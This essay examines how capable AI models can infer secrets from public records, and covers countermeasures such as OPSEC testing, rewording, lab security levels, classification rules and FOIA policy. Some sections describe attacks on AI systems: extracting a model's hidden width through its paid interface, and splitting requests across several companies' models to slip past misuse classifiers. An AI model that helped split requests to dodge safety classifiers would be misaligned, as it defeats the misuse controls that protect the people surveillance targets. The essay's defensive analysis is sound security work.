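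The same distinction explains why a leaked government assessment is stronger evidence to a rival than the same sentence from a chatbot. Suppose the rival starts with a probability of 10% that a claim is true. If a chatbot produces such a claim 60% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, its answer triples the odds and raises the probability to 25%. If the government's analysts would make the claim 90% of the time when it is true and 3% when it is false, their assessment multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability to 77%. These figures are invented, but the assessment is stronger evidence because the analysts may have informants and intercepted messages, while the chatbot's answer comes from public documents that the rival can give to its own model.

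Official assessments can still be wrong, as the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons was. A rival who sees even a wrong assessment learns what the government believes, and therefore what it may do next. A correct one may also reveal how the government found out. In June 1942, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known Japan's plans before the Battle of Midway, hinting that Americans were reading Japanese codes. The government tried to prosecute, but the Navy would not tell the grand jury what harm the report had done, because doing so would have confirmed the secret. The jurors heard no explanation of the harm and declined to bring charges.

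### Knowing and doing

When a secret is how to make something, even a confirmed answer may not be enough to make it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), based partly on interviews with American bomb designers. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and have not written down, or cannot. The designers said their computer programs only approximated an explosion, so they needed judgement to decide which results to trust. They had learned that judgement from older colleagues and nuclear tests.

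MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the skill is essential and passes only from person to person, it will disappear when the last people who have it retire. Nuclear weapons would then be partly "uninvented", even if every document survived. Another group could develop them again but would have to repeat much of the original work.

They also cited the Soviet and British bomb projects. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet copy was not ready until August 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, yet after deciding in January 1947 to build a bomb, it took more than five years to test one. The wartime project had taken about three years. These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries first had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which may explain the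 delays better than a lack of skill does. The Nth Country physicists, who had never designed a bomb, are evidence that such skill matters less, although they stopped at a paper design.

A later American problem supports the argument better. In the 2000s, the United States needed to make more of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. It had few records of the process, and most of the workers had left. Engineers reconstructed the process, but the new material wasn't right. According to a 2009 account in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and modern cleaning removed it. The original workers had not known it mattered. A spy who stole the complete archive would have had the same trouble, and so would a model trained on it.

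Other researchers have questioned how permanent such barriers are. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished skills that people can't put into words from knowledge that they could write down but haven't, because it was secret or nobody thought to mention it. His research in the 1970s had found that laboratories couldn't build a new type of laser from publications alone. They needed contact with people who had made one work, though some of what they learned from those people could have been written down. In 2014, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson treated tacit knowledge as a real obstacle to making biological weapons, but one that new technology and commercial services might reduce.

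Capable models are most likely to weaken the part of the barrier made up of knowledge that people could explain but haven't written down. A model can suggest why an attempt failed, as an experienced colleague would, and it may have been trained on thousands of accounts of similar failures. But it can't report an impurity that nobody noticed. Someone would have to run experiments to find it, and for a physical process those take time, equipment and materials.

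Software offers much less protection of this kind, because a model can practise on a computer and see at once whether an attempt works. Writing a working attack once took specialist skill, but Mythos Preview's lead over open-weight models at this task lasted only about four months.

Many secrets take no special skill to act on once they have been inferred. Someone who infers that a takeover is coming can buy the target company's shares through a stockbroker, and a government that works out where a dissident lives can send the police.

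## What this means for security practice

Few organisations can stop rivals from using capable models, but most control part of the data those models use. The armed forces manage this through a procedure called operations security (OPSEC). The Department of Commerce's *Operations Security (OPSEC)* defines it as denying adversaries information about capabilities and intentions by protecting "generally unclassified evidence" of sensitive activities.

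American forces developed OPSEC during the Vietnam War. Al Ameen recounts that an audit found routine flight filings had let the enemy anticipate one in three bombing missions, and that changes in procedure cut this to one in twenty. The White House made OPSEC a formal government programme in 1988. According to TechTarget's *What is OPSEC operations security*, the programme's support staff set out its five steps in an April 1990 monograph.

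| Step | What the organisation works out | What capable models change |
|---|---|---|
| Identify critical information | Which facts would help a rival | The list can become a set of test questions |
| Analyse threats | Who wants those facts and could get them | Rivals who could not afford analysts now count |
| Analyse vulnerabilities | Which visible clues reveal the facts | A model can try every question on the whole record |
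| Assess risk | How likely a leak is and what it would cost | Each stronger model makes the estimate out of date |
| Apply countermeasures | What to change | The owner can rerun the test to see whether the change worked |

*Joint Publication 3-13.3*, a US military doctrine manual, defines an indicator as an action or piece of open information that an adversary could use to work out critical information. Under its definition, a vulnerability exists only if the adversary can obtain the indicators and interpret them correctly in time to act. A large archive that no analyst could have read in time was therefore not a vulnerability, but it can become one when a model reads it in minutes, even if the organisation has published nothing new.

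Threat assessments can go out of date in the same way. Under U.S. Army guidance, staff should ask who wants the information, whether there is more than one adversary and whether any adversary can get it. The Department of Defense has tables for scoring the value of the information, the threat and the vulnerability. Scores that assume human analysts do all the reading may now be too low.

### Testing a public record

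The owner of a secret can test its exposure more easily than an outside researcher, because the owner already knows the right answers. The owner can list the questions a rival would ask, have a strong model answer them from public sources, and check the model's answers.

Al Ameen's question list for companies is a useful template. It covers fifteen areas, including ownership, suppliers and pending deals, and 41 of its 128 questions depend on an earlier answer. For example, the question about who the other party to a deal is applies only if there is a deal. A list like this shows what an organisation wants to hide, so it needs as much protection as the secrets. Running the test with an open-weight model on the organisation's own computers keeps the questions private, but that model may miss something that a rival with the best closed model would find.

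The test also has to cover more than the organisation's own publications. Al Ameen examined two kinds of technical record that companies create without writing any prose. One is the internet's public address system, where companies post codes to prove to suppliers that they own a web address. The other is the public log of the certificates that browsers use to check websites. He found 13 of Apple's suppliers and 23 of Palantir's, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in the address records. None appeared in the text he had collected about either company. Palantir's certificates also listed 483 numbered addresses for its Foundry software in August 2026, up from 38 in October 2023, which suggests how fast its installations multiplied.

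Some of the model's correct answers will be guesses, and asking for supporting quotations does not reliably identify them. In the 359 cases where Al Ameen's program was right by guessing "no", Mistral Medium 3.5 gave 72 answers with accurate quotations, but 40 of those answers were wrong. An owner who believed those 40 answers would have rewritten documents that revealed nothing.

Al Ameen proposes a stricter check, which he has not yet tried. The tester asks the question again with only the quoted passage and sees whether the answer still follows. This check works for facts that somebody has stated outright. For a conclusion that rests on several weak clues, the owner can rerun the test without some of the documents and see how far the model's confidence falls. Removing documents one at a time isn't enough, because if two documents each reveal the secret, the model will still find it when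 either is missing, and both will look harmless.

Such tests are cheap to run. Running each of Al Ameen's four language models on the records of all sixteen invented firms cost between 3 cents and $2.73, though a real company's record is much larger. His own program runs on a laptop without a language model, but it can't yet replace a strong model. When he tried it on 44 documents about Apple, it answered only 10 of the 128 questions, and at least two answers were plainly wrong, including one that named Apple as its own main competitor.

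*What is Operations Security (OPSEC)?*, a guide from the US Marine Corps' installations command (MCICOM), tells units to repeat the five OPSEC steps throughout every operation. Later models may be able to infer more from archived text, which is a reason to keep repeating the steps after the operation ends, for as long as the secret matters. The owner of the secret can't withdraw that text, but may be able to make what a model infers from it useless by moving the unit, announcing the deal early or changing supplier.

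### Rewriting, deleting and adding

Al Ameen tested three ways of hiding facts about his invented firms. He used 188 facts that his own program could recover, each stated in a single article. The four language models had recovered between 114 and 158 of them.

In the first test, he replaced almost every statement with a true but coarser one. For example, an article that named the board of directors as having the final say on strategy now mentioned only "senior governance". Afterwards, none of the models could recover any fact it had found before. Deleting the statements worked equally well but changed 21,111 characters, while rewording them changed 12,612, or 40% fewer. Rewording also left no obvious gap to make a reader suspicious. Adding harmless true sentences did not hide any of the facts.

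Al Ameen acknowledges that this success was almost guaranteed, because each fact had only one source, which he edited. Even so, one sentence he left unchanged let the models come close to a hidden fact about hiring.

Hiding a fact that several sources reveal takes more work. Al Ameen invented sixteen people and created two records of each person's number of children and two of their email provider. When he deleted one record of each fact, all 32 facts were still recoverable. To remove the evidence completely, the owner has to change at least one item in every set of items that is enough to reveal the fact. The smallest selection that does this is called a minimum hitting set. If document A reveals a secret alone, and documents B and C reveal it together, the owner must change A and either B or C. After Al Ameen deleted such a selection, his program found no evidence for any of the 32 facts.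 Someone who always guessed the most common answer would still have been right about 22 of them.

Brightwater, the invented sensor company, could have made its wording less specific before publishing. If its job advert had mentioned "another site" instead of "our northern lab", and its conference speaker had described a large tank without giving its length, the planning notice in Hull would have been much harder to connect to the company. The notice belongs to a property firm, so Brightwater could not have changed it.

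Neutralising a few clues achieves less when there are many. In the earlier takeover example with ten independent clues, a company that neutralised three would lower the probability only from 98% to 69%. To lower it to 7.5%, the company would have to neutralise six clues, which may be more than it controls.

Decoys are less reliable than coarser wording. Al Ameen added invented searches to the activity logs of the sixteen people he studied, to hide when they usually woke and went to sleep. When he estimated those times from the most common hour, about 14 well-timed searches per person cut the correct answers from 21 to 11 out of 32, while the same number at random times cut them only to 20. But when he used the median, which the decoys were not designed to defeat, the correct answers rose from 16 to 18. Searches that shift the most common hour can pull the median towards the truth, and an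 owner rarely knows which method a rival will use. A rival with an older copy of the log can also ignore the added searches.

Companies have legal reasons to avoid decoys too, since a false statement may mislead investors. Al Ameen rules out any false or misleading statement about an important fact. Even a lawful change can attract attention. In his example, investors had estimated a retailer's sales from its order numbers. The retailer then began to skip numbers, and people detected the change by counting orders over timed intervals.

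### Security levels for AI developers

AI developers have to protect both their weights and the know-how that produced them. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends these levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper.

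| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of added protection for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments and monitoring of staff behaviour |
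| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Disconnected networks, soundproof rooms and travel rules |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's resources | No remote work on insights, and no one in more than one top compartment |

Algorithmic know-how is valuable because it substitutes for hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learns the algorithms, and has the engineers to use them, can make up for having fewer chips.

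Insights are harder to protect than weights. Weights are large files, and the second level of the 2024 framework already keeps them on servers and off laptops. An insight may fit in a sentence, and researchers carry it in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal or leak an insight. They took most of these from the earlier report and added six, including recruiting former employees, drawing researchers out in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

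A developer's own models can also leak information between its compartments. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest a technique to an engineer who isn't allowed to read the files it came from. The fourth level therefore bans assistants that run on outside computers, though a local assistant with the same access could leak techniques the same way.

The levels are based mainly on the judgement of 20 experts, not on tests against real attackers. The experts largely agreed about basic precautions. Some from cybersecurity doubted that the most expensive physical measures were worthwhile, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential.

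Two of the properties that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to describe insights are especially relevant to inference. Observability is how easily outsiders can detect an insight from a system's behaviour or other visible signs. Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable, which depends on how soon someone else discovers it or a better technique replaces it. A developer gains little from soundproof rooms if it is about to release a product that reveals its new technique. The rooms may be worth the cost for a technique that leaves no visible trace and that rivals might need years to find.

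### What outsiders can work out about AI laboratories

Even the strictest security level does little to hide what the public can already see of a laboratory. Epoch AI, for example, estimates the power capacity of AI data centres partly from satellite images and building permits. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units indicate how much power a site can use. These estimates indicate how much computing power a laboratory has, but not how it uses it.

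Such images can also contradict official statements. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published thermal images of xAI's data centre in Memphis. They showed at least 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 were running.

Job adverts reveal plans more than resources. In September 2025, *Wired* used adverts and recent hires to report that OpenAI was building a team to work on humanoid robots. An advert shows that a company is interested in a subject, but the company may later drop the project or never fill the post.

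Outsiders have also questioned what laboratories disclose about costs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, and said this excluded earlier research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimated that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. The figures measure different things, so both could be right, but the larger one is a better guide to what a competitor would need.

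A model's answers can reveal parts of its design. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models through the ordinary paid interface, for less than $20. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, which may hold tens of thousands, but it computes all the scores from a much shorter list of h internal numbers. The scores can therefore vary in only h independent ways, and anyone who collects more than h complete sets of scores can calculate h, known as the model's width, which OpenAI had not published. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the problem.

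The attack recovered only a small part of each model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a subtle training trick may leave no sign in a model's behaviour, while outsiders easily noticed and copied the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI released its first one in September 2024 and hid most of the model's written reasoning. DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model four months later. Hiding the reasoning may have protected some details, but users could see that the model took longer and gave better answers.

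### Controls on answers

A developer that keeps its weights private can also use classifiers, which are separate models that check users' requests and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic introduced new ones after it found people misusing Claude. It presents them as a defence against misuse for both surveillance and weapons, but it mentions only weapons development when describing what they block. It is therefore unclear how far they prevent attempts to find people.

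Anthropic expects its classifiers to be imperfect, because the engineering skills involved also have civilian uses. Requests to infer something are at least as hard to judge. A journalist checking a war photograph may ask the same question about it as an army choosing a target. Someone can also split the work into individually harmless questions and send them to several companies' models, so that no single company sees all of them. A database that judges each query separately misses a tracker attack for a similar reason.

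These controls apply only to people who use Anthropic's services. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which came close to Anthropic's best model on the home-finding test, and run it without the controls. Anthropic treats open-weight models as a "reality check" on how much safety can come from controlling closed ones. The controls still block some users of the strongest models, and they let the company notice misuse and close accounts.

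An organisation testing its own exposure should include a model that doesn't refuse. If it counts refusals, such as GPT-4o's in Chen and colleagues' profiling study, as failures to infer, its public record will look safer than it is.

### Marking what a model produces

Government agencies have another problem when their own staff use models, because officials normally mark a new document according to the markings on its sources. If every source is unclassified, officials following this procedure would mark the model's answer unclassified too, even when the combined information reveals enough to qualify for classification by compilation.

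The Pentagon was working on this by early 2024. Its Task Force Lima, set up in August 2023 to guide the military's use of generative AI, had 18 months to finish its work, including a classification guide for language models. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* reports that the task force's leader, Captain Xavier Lugo, was confident that unclassified data combined by a model could add up to something classified, because this already happened without AI. Someone might combine several small disclosures and learn where a unit would be and when, or learn more than the military intended from maintenance manuals. The new problem with AI was the speed and the amount of material. Lugo also doubted that anyone could tell whether a model's answer was real.

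Lugo's team was also helping an interagency group write guidelines for the whole government. The Pentagon closed the task force in December 2024 and created a new unit, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, to speed up its use of AI. It isn't publicly clear whether the task force finished its guide.

Lugo's doubt about whether a model's answers are real complicates any rule for marking them as classified. If officials classify an answer only when it is correct, anyone who sees the marking can infer that the answer is correct. If they classify answers whether or not they are correct, they will protect a lot of invented claims.

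An agency could list the subjects on which combinations of public information are sensitive. Staff would treat every model answer on those subjects as provisionally classified until an official had reviewed it. Like a Glomar response, the marking would not reveal whether an answer was right, because right and wrong answers would both receive it. Staff would also keep the question and the list of sources with the answer, so that the reviewer could check whether the sources support it and whether together they reveal something that none reveals alone, as the executive order requires. The public sources would keep their own markings.

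The rule's weakness is the amount of reviewing it requires. A model can write answers much faster than officials can check them, so provisional markings could become permanent because nobody has time to review them.

### Whether to publish less

Some people think agencies should be more careful about what they release. In the graduate thesis *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*, Simmons argues that the Freedom of Information Act suits paper records, but agencies now release large digital datasets that AI can combine. Requesters don't have to say why they want records, so an agency can't treat a hostile requester differently from a journalist. Simmons argues that sophisticated groups use bulk requests and lawsuits to reconstruct sensitive law-enforcement databases. In *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks*, Seldon adds that such datasets can reveal how agencies operate.

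Simmons wants the Act to take account of what records reveal in combination. She also recommends applying existing federal data-protection rules and using AI to check records before release. The risk she describes is plausible, but neither Seldon's article nor her school's summary of the thesis names a case of someone rebuilding a database this way.

Simmons is a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which has its own reasons to want fewer disclosures. Baron and Wilczek (2026) cite an article suggesting that ICE may be breaking the law to stonewall reporters. They also cite evidence that agencies were already wary of the Act when Congress debated it.

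Federal FOIA requests nearly doubled in five years, to 1.5 million in 2024, while the number of staff handling them stayed the same, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026). Some of the increase came from automated requests funded by right-wing donors. If officials also had to compare each record with everything already public, requesters would wait even longer unless software did much of the comparing.

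Software may help with that. Klein reports that the State Department has trained models on its reviewers' past decisions and used the models to review more than 450,000 diplomatic cables for release. Agencies will need such tools because they have to review classified records after 25 years, and the volume is growing fast. President Clinton's library holds 4 terabytes of digital records, while President Obama's holds 250. AI could also help requesters. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Research contest winners examine new ways of improving government transparency* lists AI among the winners' proposals for widening access to government information.

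Klein takes the risk from rivals' models seriously but calls a drastic cut in transparency "deeply misguided". Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged in 2023 that the government already classifies too much. Klein also thinks intelligence agencies depend on public trust for their powers. Outsiders combine records to expose official wrongdoing, as flight records helped them do in Abu Zubaydah's case. An agency that withholds records because someone might combine them also makes wrongdoing harder to expose.

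Klein considers two ways agencies could release less. Former CIA director William Colby proposed that they publish what the public needs for political decisions and withhold technical detail. Klein doubts that officials would keep to this distinction, because they would be tempted to call awkward material technical. Agencies could also publish summaries instead of original documents, but he expects that few people would trust the summaries.

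He prefers narrower changes. Before releasing a document, an agency would have models try to infer the redacted text, as well as any secrets that could be worked out by combining the document with earlier releases. To imitate a well-informed rival, the agency would have to give its model the kinds of material the rival may hold, including stolen files. Even a thorough test would give only limited assurance, because nobody can fully predict what another model will infer.

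Agencies could also change how they redact. A black box over the original text shows how long the hidden passage is. If a rival is considering 32 equally likely names for a secret programme and only four of them fit the box, the box's length has removed three of the five bits of uncertainty. Canadian oversight bodies avoid this by replacing the passage with a short description in square brackets, such as "a specific document".

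The drawback is that readers no longer see the original page and have to trust the description. Klein suggests that the court or oversight body that wrote the document also write the bracketed text, and that the reviewing agency only check that nothing classified remains. This works for new documents, but rivals can keep their copies of every page agencies have already released with black boxes.
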